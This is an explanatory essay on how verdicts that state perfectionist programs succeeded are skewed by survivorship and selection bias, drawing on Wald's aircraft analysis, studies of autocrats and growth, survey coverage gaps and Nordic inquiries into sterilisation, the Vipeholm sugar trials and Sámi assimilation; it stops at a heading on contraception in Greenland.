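# Whose verdict counts when a state's attempt to make people live well is called a success

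## What is state perfectionism, and what is claimed when it is called a success?

State perfectionism is the use of state power, by law, institutions or persuasion, to promote a particular conception of the good life. A program is one organised effort of this kind. The programs usually called successes are mass schooling, public health measures, housing schemes and language policies. Calling a program a success means judging that it made life better overall, by some standard and for some set of people. Such verdicts are hard to trust because, over a few decades, a program can change both the standard people judge by and which people are still there to judge.

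### A theory of the good and a doctrine about states

In moral philosophy, perfectionism is a theory of what is good for human beings. *Perfectionism* (Hurka 2021) lists knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals as goods that perfectionists have historically defended. Some perfectionists simply list such goods and others ground the list in human nature, but all of them take the goods to be objective. As Steven Wall explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, perfectionists deny that a thing is good because people desire or enjoy it. Hedonists measure a life by its pleasures and desire theorists by how far the person gets what they want, whereas a perfectionist can think that a contented person is living badly. So for a perfectionist, the approval of the people affected can never be what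 makes a program a success, though it may be evidence that they got something worth having.

Franz Mang and Joseph Chan's *Perfectionism* (Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, 2022) describes the political doctrine as the view that a government may, and perhaps must, encourage good ways of living and discourage bad ones. Its examples are mild ones, namely museum subsidies, public libraries, nature conservation and lessons on the harm of recreational drugs. Someone can accept the theory of the good and reject this doctrine about states. For example, friendship is plausibly an objective good, but a government ministry to promote it would probably do more harm than good.

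The best-known opponents of the doctrine are neutralists, above all John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* summarises it, Rawls treats disagreement between religious and philosophical worldviews as an effectively permanent feature of modern societies, and asks how citizens who disagree in this way can use collective coercive power legitimately. Neutralists answer that a state should not justify its actions by appeal to conceptions of the good on which reasonable people differ. Joseph Raz had already argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". He also held that a perfectionist state need not pick one best life, since there are many good and incompatible ones. Wall thinks that neutralists overvalue the goods of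 agreement, and he has proposed a restricted neutrality that covers only ideals that reason cannot rank against each other. The neutralist objection concerns the reasons a state may act on, so even a well-founded verdict that a program succeeded would not answer it.

Programs also differ in their means. A coercive program bans things or punishes people, for instance by fining parents who keep their children out of school, while a non-coercive one subsidises, advertises or adds an option. Philosophers dispute where the line falls. Gerald Gaus holds that all political power is unavoidably coercive, and *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* answers him by defending programs whose coercion is only indirect. Jeremy Waldron, whom Wall quotes, objects even to non-coercive programs, because he thinks that deliberately changing people's payoffs manipulates them and treats them as incapable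 of deciding on the merits. The difference in means probably also affects what evidence people can find when they later judge a program. A court register is likely to list a fined parent, but there may be no record of a printer who closed down because the subsidies went to books in another language.

### Five questions behind a verdict

Anyone who calls a program a success has answered five questions, often without noticing: who judges, whose lives count, what would have happened without the program (the counterfactual), which values set the standard, and when the program is judged. An invented case shows how much the verdict depends on each answer.

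A country has a lowland majority and a hill minority with its own language. In 1960 the government makes the lowland language the only language of schooling and public employment, and teachers punish children who speak the hill language in class. By 2020 nearly every hill family speaks the lowland language at home, and few people under seventy can hold a conversation in the hill language. Average hill incomes have risen from 50 to 90 per cent of lowland ones. The education ministry compares income and literacy among the people now living in the hills with the figures from 1960, adds a survey in which 65 per cent of current hill residents approve of the program, and declares it a success.

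The first question is whose lives count. The ministry's survey draws its respondents from the 600,000 hill-born adults who live in the country, which is its sampling frame. Another 250,000 live abroad, and many of them left because of the schools. If only 10 per cent of the emigrants approve, then 390,000 residents and 25,000 emigrants approve, which is 415,000 people out of 850,000, or just under 49 per cent. Including the emigrants would therefore remove the majority without anyone changing their mind.

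How much the program raised incomes also depends on what it is compared with. The ministry credits it with the whole rise of 40 points. But a road reached the hills in the same years. Across the border, where a similar road arrived and the schools taught in both languages, hill incomes rose from 50 to 85 per cent of lowland ones. If the neighbour is a fair comparison, the program added five points to what bilingual schooling would have achieved. Compared with no schools at all, its effect might look much larger. People who disagree about whether a program "worked" are often comparing it with different alternatives.

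The ministry chose income and literacy as the values for judging the program. The program is close to a total failure if it is judged instead by the survival of a language and its songs. Perfectionists can disagree here. One prizes the learning and careers that the lowland language opened up, while another, recalling Raz's remark about cherished aspects of culture, sees a state destroying the sort of thing it ought to protect.

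Even if everybody agrees to count both income and the ties between generations, it matters who judges, because no formula fixes how much income makes up for a grandmother being unable to talk to her grandchildren. Given the same figures, ministry officials and a panel of former pupils may well reach opposite verdicts.

A verdict of success depends partly on its date, which is the easiest factor to overlook. In 1970 the hill schools were full of children who could not follow their lessons, and an inspector would have reported a disaster. In 1995 the first large group of hill graduates was entering the professions. By 2020 some of their children were paying for evening classes in the language their grandparents had lost. The date also affects who is alive to judge. Anyone who was twenty in 1960 was eighty in 2020, so most of the parents who saw the schools change had died before the ministry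 held its survey, and their views were missing without any official having to exclude them.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging from the cases or people that remain visible after some process has removed the others. In the standard illustration, from the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald of Columbia University's Statistical Research Group studied how easily enemy fire brought down aircraft. Analysts could count the holes only in the planes that came back.

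In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of his wartime memoranda, Wald (1980) proved that those holes alone cannot settle the question. If a plane is divided into two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first, the enemy may never have hit the second, or every plane hit there may have gone down. The returning planes would look the same either way. To tell which happened, an analyst needs to know from another source how hits fall across a plane. Wald suggested getting this from the known spread of the guns or from trials with dummy bullets.

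With that knowledge the lost planes become partly recoverable. In Wald's hypothetical example 400 planes set out and 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let q be the probability that a plane survives a single hit, and assume that earlier hits do not weaken it. The planes that returned with one hit, 17 per cent of the total, are then a fraction q of all those that would have taken exactly one hit had the bullets been harmless. Dividing by q puts the missing ones back. The same step with q² restores the planes with two hits, and so on. The restored groups must add up to the 40 per cent of planes that did not come home untouched, on the assumption that enemy fire accounts for every loss:

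0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.400

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so an average hit downs a plane 15 per cent of the time. For a particular part, Wald multiplied q by the part's share of the holes seen and divided by its expected share of the hits. The engines make up 26.9 per cent of the plane's area but show only 19.3 per cent of the holes. That gives a survival probability of 0.61, so a hit on an engine downs the plane 39 per cent of the time. A hit on the fuselage, which shows twice as many holes as the engines, downs the plane 5 per cent of the time.

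In the popular story, Wald tells the generals to put their armour where the holes are not. The mathematics does not depend on this anecdote, and Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no such advice in the memoranda, which are highly technical. The nearest support is a later recollection by W. Allen Wallis, a chronicler of the group's work, that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most holes.

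Wald needed to know how many planes set out and how the hits were distributed, and he couldn't learn either from the surviving planes alone. To judge the hill schools, we would similarly need a register of everyone the program reached and some record of what it did to them. Without these, high approval among the people who still live in the hills could mean that the program hurt few people, or that those it hurt most have left or died.

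The comparison breaks down at one point. A hole in a wing means the same thing whatever the plane has been through, but the meaning of an opinion may depend on what its holder has been through, because the schools that taught the lowland language could also have taught their pupils to prize it. A researcher who traced every emigrant would still have this problem with the people who stayed.

### Preference, endorsement and induced preference

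A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A hill-born mother who would rather raise her children in the lowland language has a preference between two languages, but holding that preference is not the same as judging the government of 1960.

To endorse a program is to judge that the state was right to adopt it. A person can accept a program or like its results without endorsing it. A pupil who sat the examinations and never protested accepted the program, perhaps because nothing else was on offer. Now a civil servant with a good pension, she can be glad to speak the lowland language and still hold that nobody had the right to beat the other one out of her. The ministry's survey asked whether she "approves", and her answer could mean that she accepted the program, likes its results or endorses it. Endorsement is retrospective when a person gives it after the program has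 taken effect.

Philosophers also use "endorsement" to mean a person's affirmation of an activity in their own life. The endorsement constraint holds that an activity cannot improve a person's life unless that person endorses its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why the strength of this condition matters. Suppose that people with no opinion about art visit museums because the government gives them a tax break for going. If endorsement means positively affirming the value of art, the visits do not yet improve their lives. If it means only not being alienated from the activity, they may already benefit. On either reading, approval is part of what makes a program succeed, whereas other perfectionists treat it only as evidence of success. A government that accepts the constraint therefore has a motive to produce the approval.

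A preference is induced when a person holds it because a program acted on them, whether through lessons, prices or the disappearance of alternatives. (An adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to restricted options, is a narrower idea.) Not every induced preference should be dismissed. George Sher, a defender of perfectionism, points out that no government can avoid shaping its citizens' preferences by non-rational means, since even policies with other aims change what people want and what it costs them. Hostility can also be induced. A hill activist whose devotion to the old language began with a caning at school holds an induced preference, and so does the contented civil servant. If this alone disqualified an opinion, both would lose their say, along with nearly everyone who went through the schools.

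### Accuracy and authority

A critic can complain that a verdict of success is inaccurate because, by the stated standard, the lives of the stated people did not go better than they would have otherwise. A separate complaint is that the people who gave the verdict lacked authority, meaning the standing to settle the matter for themselves or for anyone else.

Knowledge of a program's effects and the standing to judge it can easily belong to different people. A foreign economist with complete records might get every effect of the hill schools right and still have no standing to declare that the benefits justified the loss of the language. A woman whom the teachers punished may be badly wrong about what the program did to average incomes, but nobody can overrule her on whether she forgives it.

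Induced preferences raise problems of both accuracy and authority. If the schools raised approval regardless of how their pupils' lives turned out, then approval is weak evidence of how well those lives went. Even if the pupils' judgment happened to be correct, it would still be unclear whether the state may rely on a judgment that its own schools formed. The two problems also need different remedies. Tracing the 250,000 emigrants corrected the ministry's count and turned a majority into a minority. If the corrected figure had stayed above half, it would have been just as accurate, but it would not have settled whether 51 per cent of hill people can declare the program a success on behalf of the other 49.

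## Which programs and which people are missing from the verdict?

Counting the emigrants overturned the ministry's majority in favor of the hill schools. But someone had already chosen the hill schools from all the programs that states have run, and such choices shape what people believe about state perfectionism in general.

### Thirteen successes out of two hundred

Suppose that states have run 200 programs whose effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, meaning neither good nor harm. We measure the effects in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is roughly a program's typical distance from the average. People remember a program as a success only if its effect was above 1.5. About 13 programs, or 6.7 per cent, qualify, and their average effect is 1.94. Someone who knew only about those 13 would expect the next program to do a lot of good, although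 the best forecast for its effect is zero.

The average effect of the remembered programs is also nearly useless for telling a good record from a bad one. If the 200 programs had done harm on the whole, with a mean effect of −0.5, about 5 would still pass the bar, and their average effect would be 1.87. With a mean of +0.5, about 32 would pass, and their average would be 2.03. The successes have similar averages in all three cases, but the share of programs that pass differs widely. To work out that share, we need a list of the programs that failed or fizzled out, just as Wald needed to know how many planes had set out.

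In the example so far, the 13 programs really did work, and people are wrong only about what to expect from the next one. In practice, luck also affects measured results, through a good harvest or a jump in export prices, for example. If luck accounted for half the variance in the measured results, the true effects of the 13 programs would average only about 0.97.

### Autocrats and growth

No complete list of perfectionist programs seems to exist. The closest test with real data is of a different claim, that a well-meaning autocrat can make a country rich. Admirers of such rulers point to Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew or China under Deng Xiaoping. To judge how well those cases support the claim, we need to look at the other countries that had an autocrat.

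*Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) sorts 102 developing countries, 89 of them autocracies, by their growth between 1960 and 2008. Income per person grew by more than 4 per cent a year in ten countries, nine of which were autocracies. This is not strong evidence for autocracy, because those nine were only 10 per cent of the autocracies, almost exactly the rate for the whole group. The ten worst performers were also all autocracies.

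People who are impressed by the nine out of ten mistake the share of successful countries that were autocracies for the chance that an autocracy will succeed. Easterly thinks that the Growth Commission, a group of policymakers and economists sponsored by the World Bank, made this mistake in 2008. It studied thirteen countries with long runs of fast growth, only one of which Easterly counts as a democracy, and concluded that such growth "requires strong political leadership".

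The failures are also harder to recall. Over the same period the *New York Times* published about 42,000 articles per successful autocracy and 5,700 per failed one. Easterly did not adjust for population, because he wanted to know what readers come across, whatever the reason. China probably accounts for some of the gap. But when he compared logarithms, which reduces the influence of countries with very heavy coverage, the successes still had about four times the coverage, and in two development journals they had more than twice as much.

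Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They credited each autocrat with all the growth during their rule, which favours those who were lucky. They called an autocrat growth-positive if that growth was so far above the baseline that only 2.5 per cent of rulers would reach it by chance. Chance alone should therefore produce about 17 growth-positive autocrats. Rizio and Skali found about 22, or 3.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). They also found that 6.8 per cent were growth-negative, with growth equally far below the baseline, which is far more than the 2.5 per cent expected by chance.

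Even among the 189 autocrats who ruled for more than ten years, and so had more time to affect growth, only 2.1 per cent were growth-positive. Rizio and Skali ran 68 versions of the test, with other definitions of autocracy and other economic outcomes, and in none of them were good autocrats significantly more common than chance at the 5 per cent level. They also considered survivorship bias. Rulers are more likely to lose power during a slump, so the data should contain too many years under rulers who did well. Allowing for this lowered the growth-positive share to between 1.6 and 2.2 per cent, depending on the method, and raised the growth-negative share to between 9.7 and 15.5 per cent.

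Even a growth-positive autocrat may have taken over an economy that was already booming. Rizio and Skali checked for this with a regression discontinuity design, comparing growth shortly before and shortly after these rulers took power. They found no statistically significant jump and concluded that the growth-positive autocrats had largely inherited growth that was already under way.

I would put less weight on this than on the count of autocrats.

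The estimates for the growth-positive group are all positive, at roughly 3 to 6 percentage points a year, but their standard errors are about 3 to 5 points, so the data fit both no change and a large improvement. For the growth-negative group, the estimates show a fall of between 6.5 and 9.6 points, significant in all but one version. Part of that fall probably comes from how the rulers were selected. Rizio and Skali picked them because growth was poor after they arrived, and years picked for being bad will tend to look worse than the years before them, even if only by chance. The same kind of selection should make a jump more likely in the growth-positive group, so the lack of a clear one is somewhat more telling.

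Growth is a noisy measure of how well somebody rules. In Easterly's larger dataset, which runs from 1858 to 2004, average growth varied between autocrats with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, while growth within an autocrat's term varied by 6.3. He then replaced the growth figures with random numbers that had the same yearly noise but no leader effects. The average growth of these simulated leaders still varied by 4.0 points, because averages over a few years are unreliable. In the real data, differences between leaders explained 45 per cent of the variance in growth under autocracy and 55 per cent under democracy, the reverse of what we would expect if autocracy were the bigger gamble on the person at the top, as is popularly believed. In one of his smaller samples the share was higher for autocracies, at 59 per cent against 54 for democracies, and in every sample he could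 reject the idea that leaders make no difference.

With that much noise, an autocrat who rules for nine years, the average in Rizio and Skali's data, has to beat the baseline by about 4 points a year to count as growth-positive. A ruler who added 2 points a year, which would be a great achievement, usually wouldn't count. So the count doesn't rule out some good autocrats, but an impressive growth record is poor evidence that a ruler is one of them, since luck alone would produce nearly as many such records.

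### What the successes have in common

People who collect successes usually go on to ask what caused them. The political scientist Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this goes wrong. Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico noticed that all five governments kept labour weak while their economies boomed, and many concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or run by the state, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982.

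Geddes found that labour repression seemed to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth within East Asia. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Many governments had repressed labour without getting a boom, but studies of economic miracles leave them out. Studying only East Asia had the same effect as selecting countries for their fast growth, because East Asian countries grew by 5.2 per cent a year on average and African ones by 1.0. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory that repression helps growth, since comparing only two variables could hide a relationship that would appear after controlling for other factors.

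An admirer of language programs could easily repeat the error. If every celebrated program had strict schools, the admirer might credit the strictness without checking how many forgotten programs were just as strict. Geddes still values studies of successes for working out how an outcome came about and for suggesting possible causes. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that the bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise beyond their cases. When every case is highly successful, the outcomes hardly differ, and a real cause can appear to have little effect.

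Choosing where a story stops can bias it in the same way. Geddes's example is an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman on inflation in Chile, which fell from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Hirschman ended his account there and suggested that the groups fighting over the national income would in time learn that the fight was futile. There was no sign of this in the later figures. A historian who ends the story of a program in its best year is also choosing by outcome, even if the story stops there only because that is when it was written.

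### What growth leaves out

None of this gives a success rate for perfectionist programs. Rizio and Skali adopt a definition on which a benevolent autocrat tries to maximise economic output, whereas a perfectionist state may knowingly give up some income to keep a language alive or teach its citizens philosophy. Their closest measure of such aims is public spending. Autocrats who spent unusually much on education were about as common as chance predicts (3.8 per cent of 182), and those who spent unusually little were much more common (9.3 per cent). But education spending does not measure what pupils learned or whether it was worth learning.

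Rizio and Skali also judged rulers rather than individual programs, and a ruler who wrecks the economy may still run an excellent literacy campaign. Elected governments run perfectionist programs too, including the museums and libraries that moderate perfectionists often cite. As in the growth studies, a few famous successes can be part of an overall record no better than chance, and only a count of the attempts will reveal it.

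Readers can make the opposite mistake with a collection of failures. Among the 200 imaginary programs, the 13 or so worst have an average effect of −1.94, and someone who had read only about those would expect the next program to be a disaster. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* is subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, and the word "certain" makes it plain that he chose his cases. In a passage that Easterly quotes, Scott describes planners who trust scientific expertise and regard political interests as an obstacle to it. To show that this attitude makes schemes fail, we would need to know how common it was among planners whose schemes worked. But a few well-documented disasters are enough to refute the claim that such schemes are safe.

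### People whom interviewers cannot reach

The evidence that people approve of a program usually comes from a household survey. The organisers randomly select districts from the last census, list the dwellings in each, randomly select some of those, and interview one resident of each. Someone who sleeps in a prison or under a bridge has no chance of being selected. Interviewing more households does not correct this, and neither does giving extra weight to poor respondents, unless their views happen to match those of the people left out.

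The health economist Carr-Hill (2013), in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*, lists three groups that household surveys omit by design: homeless people, people in institutions, and mobile people such as nomads. In practice the surveys also under-represent slum dwellers, people in fragile or disjointed households, and people in dangerous areas. He estimates that the surveys, and many censuses, miss 250 million people worldwide. *Non-Household Populations* (Carr-Hill 2015) extends the argument to a rich country, the United Kingdom. An international ranking of happiness or life satisfaction based on household interviews will have the same gap.

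The global figure is very rough. In an earlier paper, *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals*, Carr-Hill put it at 300 to 350 million. This includes 20 million hospital beds, 10 million prisoners, and between 36 and 73 million refugees, displaced and stateless people. The largest item, 83 to 176 million slum dwellers, rests on his assumption that surveys miss between one in ten and one in five of them. He based this partly on informal conversations with census officials. Counting hospital beds probably overstates the problem, since an interviewer could find most patients at home a few weeks later. He could not find a credible number for the homeless, and the often-repeated figure of 100 million street children has no basis in fact.

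The reasons a survey can't reach some people matter when judging a program. Carr-Hill notes that in many developing countries the census enumerators are police or other officials who check identity papers, which gives anyone at odds with the state a reason to avoid them. A program can also put people out of reach directly. If a state jails parents who keep their children away from its schools, the survey will miss the most determined opponents because they opposed the program.

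Emigrants are missing for different reasons. Carr-Hill points out that refugees do not count as part of any nation's population, so no national survey covers them. Surveys in their new country may include other emigrants, but the interviewers there have no reason to ask them about the schools they left behind.

No survey can include the dead. The earliest witnesses die of old age, as they did in the hills, and any deaths the program caused remove some of the people it hurt most. Researchers with a good register can recover their names and perhaps what happened to them, but can only guess what they would have thought of the program. They might base that guess on letters, relatives, or people who survived the same treatment, though the survivors may well have had a milder version of it.

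### How much a full count changes

Consider a program that affected 1,000 people. The figures for the last group include a guess about what the dead would have thought.

| Group | People | Share approving | Number approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 880 | 80% | 704 |
| Minority still living in households | 70 | 30% | 21 |
| Institutionalized, dead or emigrated | 50 | 10% | 5 |

If interviewers reach all but the last 50 of 1,000 people, they will record 725 approvals from 950, or 76 per cent. A full count gives 730 approvals, or 73 per cent. Although nine in ten of the missing people object to the program, including them lowers approval by about three points, not much more than the ordinary margin of error in a poll of 1,000. Guesses about whether the dead would have approved also make little difference, since the full figure would be 77.5 per cent if all 50 missing people had approved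 and 72.5 per cent if none had.

The correction equals the missing share of the population multiplied by the gap in approval between the people interviewed and the people missed. Here that is 5 per cent of a 66-point gap, or about 3 points. In the hill country it was 29 per cent of a 55-point gap, or 16 points. With the same two approval rates, a full count would eliminate the majority among these 1,000 people only if about 40 per cent of them had been missed. Better sampling will therefore usually not overturn a popular verdict when few people are harmed, and it cannot settle whether a majority may outvote those people.

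Better sampling matters much more for finding out how the program treated the people it hurt most. Suppose these are the minority and the missing people together, 120 in all. The interviewers reach only 70 of them and record 30 per cent approval, but approval among all 120 is 22 per cent. The 50 people they miss are 5 per cent of the population but 42 per cent of the worst affected. Carr-Hill's estimates show the same pattern. The people he counts as missing are up to 5 per cent of humanity, but if they all belong to the poorest fifth, they are up to a quarter of that fifth. A ministry would tell its readers far more by publishing approval separately for each group, with the number of people it had failed to reach, than by correcting the total from 76 to 73.

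Losing people from the count can also affect which programs become famous. Suppose two programs each affect 1,000 people, of whom 600 approve. After the first, everyone stays, and approval in a survey is 60 per cent. After the second, half of the 400 opponents emigrate or die, so 600 of the remaining 800 people approve, or 75 per cent. If observers call a program a success once approval passes 70 per cent, only the second will qualify. A collection of admired programs may therefore contain a disproportionate number whose critics left or died.

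## What did later inquiries find about the people who bore the costs?

A program looks better once its critics have left or died, but sometimes enough of them survive that a journalist or a parliament seeks them out decades later. This has happened with several programs run by the Nordic welfare states, which people abroad often hold up as models of good government.

Two of the cases below, the sterilisation program and the sugar trials at Vipeholm hospital, concern Swedes who lived in institutions or under the supervision of welfare officials. The other two, the assimilation of Sámi, Kven and Forest Finn people in Norway and the Danish contraception campaign in Greenland, concern minorities. We know about all four because somebody reopened them, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a good reputation hides serious harm. But we can compare an early verdict with a later one based on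 more of the witnesses' accounts.

| | Sterilisation in Sweden | Sugar trials at Vipeholm | Assimilation in Norway | Contraception in Greenland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Fewer children of parents whom officials considered inferior | To find out how diet causes tooth decay | To replace minority languages and customs with Norwegian ones | Fewer births, and through them better living standards |
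| People affected | About 63,000, nine in ten of them women | 660 residents, about 50 of whom ended up with ruined teeth | Several generations of Sámi, Kven and Forest Finn people | At least 4,000 women and girls |
| Who had approved | Most political parties and the Lutheran church | The government that wanted the research | Parliament and the school authorities | Danish health officials |
| What reopened the question | A newspaper series in 1997, 62 years after the first operations | Academic studies in the 1990s, about 40 years after the results came out | Sámi pressure from 2004, over a century after the policy began | Two women's accounts in 2019 and a podcast in 2022, over 50 years after the first trial |
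| Still unknown | Exactly how many people agreed freely | What the residents thought | How many families gave up their language or identity | How many women had not consented |
| Remedy | 175,000 kronor each for just under 2,000 people | Apparently none | A parliamentary apology in 2024 and a set of cultural measures | An apology in 2025, and 300,000 kroner per woman from 2026 |

### Sterilisation and the "people's home"

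The Swedish Social Democrats called the welfare state they built from the 1930s the *folkhem*, or people's home, a country where the state looks after everyone as a good family would. In 1934 parliament passed a law allowing doctors to sterilise some people with mental illnesses or disabilities, and it widened the law in 1941. According to the Eugenics Archive, an online reference work, the 1934 law had broad support from the other parties and the Lutheran church. Doctors sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1976, more than in any other European country except Nazi Germany.

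Leif Persson, vice chairman of the board that handled compensation, said the law had required sterilizations to be voluntary from 1941, "but we know that many people were sterilized against their will" (*Sweden pays sterilization victims*, Deseret News, 1999). Some of the pressure came through the welfare system. Many of the women who spoke out in 1997 said they had agreed because they would otherwise have lost their children or their benefits, according to *Sweden’s Dirty Secret*, a Los Angeles Times editorial. A signature in the archive therefore does not show whether a person agreed freely.

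Maciej Zaremba, a journalist at the newspaper Dagens Nyheter, reopened the question with two articles in August 1997. Forum för levande historia, a Swedish public agency that teaches about crimes against humanity, describes them as an attack on the Social Democrats' view of human beings and on the idyllic picture of the people's home. New contributions to the debate appeared almost every day for six weeks. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sterilization Effort in Sweden for Racial Purposes Is Revealed* that the health and social affairs minister, Margot Wallström, called what had happened "nothing but barbaric". She said she was ready to review the rules that prevented victims from claiming damages.

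The number of sterilisations was already public when Zaremba wrote about it. The Eugenics Archive takes its total of 63,000 from a work that the historian Gunnar Broberg published in 1996, the year before the scandal. Ratzka (1997), a campaigner for disabled people's rights, pointed out that the sterilisation records were all in archives open to researchers and journalists. Wennerberg, in *Sterilization and Propaganda*, was sceptical about how the story spread and traced the worldwide news reports to Zaremba's articles alone. The figures seem to have become a scandal only when somebody contrasted them with Swedes' flattering account of their own state.

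The government then appointed a former university chancellor, Carl-Gustaf Andrén, to investigate. According to the Swedish Government Offices' *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1937-1975 och regeringens åtgärder*, he had to find out how many sterilisations there had been and on what grounds, and propose compensation for people sterilised against their will or on someone else's initiative. Sterilisation on someone else's initiative could include the case of a woman who had signed a form that an official put in front of her. For the final report, *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935-1975* (2000), Andrén's team combined archive work with interviews and a special study of coercion and consent. Two researchers had about three months to carry out the special study.

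By November 1999 more than 500 people had applied for compensation and 178 had received it. In the end just under 2,000 people received it, about 3 per cent of everyone the doctors had sterilised. That percentage is a poor measure of how common coercion was. Presumably some of the others had wanted the operation, and some did not want to describe it to a board of strangers. Many had died by the time the payments began, when a woman sterilised at 30 in 1946, the peak year, would have been 83.

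### The sugar trials at Vipeholm

Sweden set up a public dental service in 1938, but its dentists could not keep up. Bommenel's (2006) doctoral thesis on the trials, *Sockerförsöket*, reports that 99.99 per cent of Swedes had tooth decay in 1942. The government proposed research as the solution. Scientists already suspected diet, but according to the food blog Edible Geography, they disagreed over whether sugar attacked the teeth directly or decay was a symptom of poor nutrition in general.

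The Vipeholm research ran from 1943 to 1960 at a state hospital near Lund for people with learning disabilities. Many of the residents lived there more or less permanently, and the staff decided what they ate. For two years the researchers gave residents large amounts of sugar, some of it as sticky sweets between meals. In 1949 they switched to a more normal diet rich in carbohydrates. By then about 50 of the 660 subjects had completely ruined teeth, according to *Sugar experiments of mental patients*, innovations report's summary of Bommenel's thesis. The trials showed that sticky sweets between meals do the most damage. Swedish health officials later advised parents to limit sweets to one day a week, and many families still keep the custom of "Saturday sweets".

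The confectionery industry disliked the results, and the researchers delayed publishing them until 1953. In the scandal that followed, critics accused the researchers of having sold out to the industry. People were angry on behalf of dental patients who had waited too long for good advice, but paid little attention to the residents who had supplied the evidence. Nobody started a public debate about the ethics of the experiments themselves, and the first studies of that question appeared only in the 1990s.

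Ross (2026), in *The Vipeholm Experiments*, judges the trials by the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. She finds that the researchers obtained inadequate consent or none, and that they used vulnerable people although other subjects were available. She also rejects their defence that the work was ethical by the standards of its day. The Code appeared while the trials were still going on, so she is judging at least the later years by a standard that existed at the time.

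Later researchers could recover little of what the residents themselves thought. Bommenel worked mainly from the files of the national health authorities and the hospital, which were written by the people in charge. In a later article, Bommenel stresses the importance of making room for the reactions of people who normally have no influence on research. Some residents had died before the trials began. The Los Angeles Times (1999) relayed a report in Dagens Nyheter that more than 200 patients starved to death at Vipeholm between 1941 and 1943.

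### Assimilation in Norway, Sweden and Finland

From the mid-nineteenth century until well into the twentieth, Norwegian governments tried to turn three minorities into Norwegians. The Sámi are the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, the Kvens descend from Finnish-speaking settlers in the far north, and the Forest Finns descend from Finns who settled in the forests further south. The governments did much of this through schools, and this case is the closest of the four to the invented hill schools.

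The people affected had to campaign for an investigation. According to Norway's Sámi Parliament (Sametinget), a joint council of the Sámi parliaments began pressing in 2004 for commissions in Norway, Sweden and Finland. The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, agreed to one in 2018. According to The Barents Observer's *Norway's injustice against minorities laid out in new landmark report*, the Storting asked for a history of the policy, a review of its consequences and proposals for reconciliation. The original mandate covered only the Sámi and the Kvens. The Storting added the Forest Finns in May 2019, according to Stortinget's *The Truth and Reconciliation Commission*.

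The twelve commissioners reported in June 2023. According to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, the Storting voted 86 to 11 in November 2024 to express its "deepest regret", with the right-wing Progress Party casting the votes against. The Storting also decided on language courses, training for public servants and a centre to document the injustices. From 2027 the government must report to it on minority policy in every parliamentary term. The president of the Sámi Parliament, Silje Karine Muotka, welcomed the apology, according to the Polar Journal.

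Sweden's truth commission for the Sámi delivered its final report on 30 September 2026. The report is over 1,000 pages long, covers 400 years of treatment by state and church, and makes more than 70 proposals, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsin totuuskomissio* (2026). Reuters' *Sweden should apologise for injustices against Sami people, commission says* reports the commissioners' conclusions that the state had unilaterally taken ownership of large parts of Sámi land, mostly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and had begun to displace Sámi communities by force as early as the seventeenth. The commissioners also criticised the special schools that Sámi children had to attend, according to 8 Sidor's *Samer måste få en ursäkt* (2026). Arvidsson (2026), in *The Swedish Commission closes the Nordic Sami reconciliation initiatives*, reports that the commission conducted 270 interviews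 over five years and that its chair, Lena Nyberg, called for an urgent official apology.

An apology alone might not achieve much. Rzeczpospolita's *Byli poddawani wysiedleniom, asymilacji. Dzieciom czaszki mierzyli specjaliści od rasy* reports that a Swedish minister, Annika Åhnberg, apologised to the Sámi almost three decades ago, and that the Swedish Sámi Parliament thinks policy hardly changed as a result. In Finland, commissioners who had heard almost 400 Sámi reported in December 2025. *Finland's promise to the Sámi* points out that the government set up a parliamentary group to follow up their recommendations, at first without any Sámi members. In August 2026 the president of the Finnish Sámi Parliament was still asking for "concrete action", according to *President Näkkäläjärvi at the Historians Without Borders event* (2026).

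Nobody can say how many people these policies assimilated, because assimilation removes people from the group that investigators would count. If a Sámi couple in 1930 decided to speak only Norwegian to their children and never told them that they were Sámi, their great-grandchildren may not know that a commission might want to hear from them. Families that the policy assimilated more thoroughly are therefore less likely to appear in the testimony.

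The Sámi live in four states, but each commission answers to only one. *Forgotten responsibilities* (Kortekangas, Elgabsi and Arvidsson, 2024) examines the difficulty the commissions have in dealing with responsibility across borders.

### Contraception in Greenland

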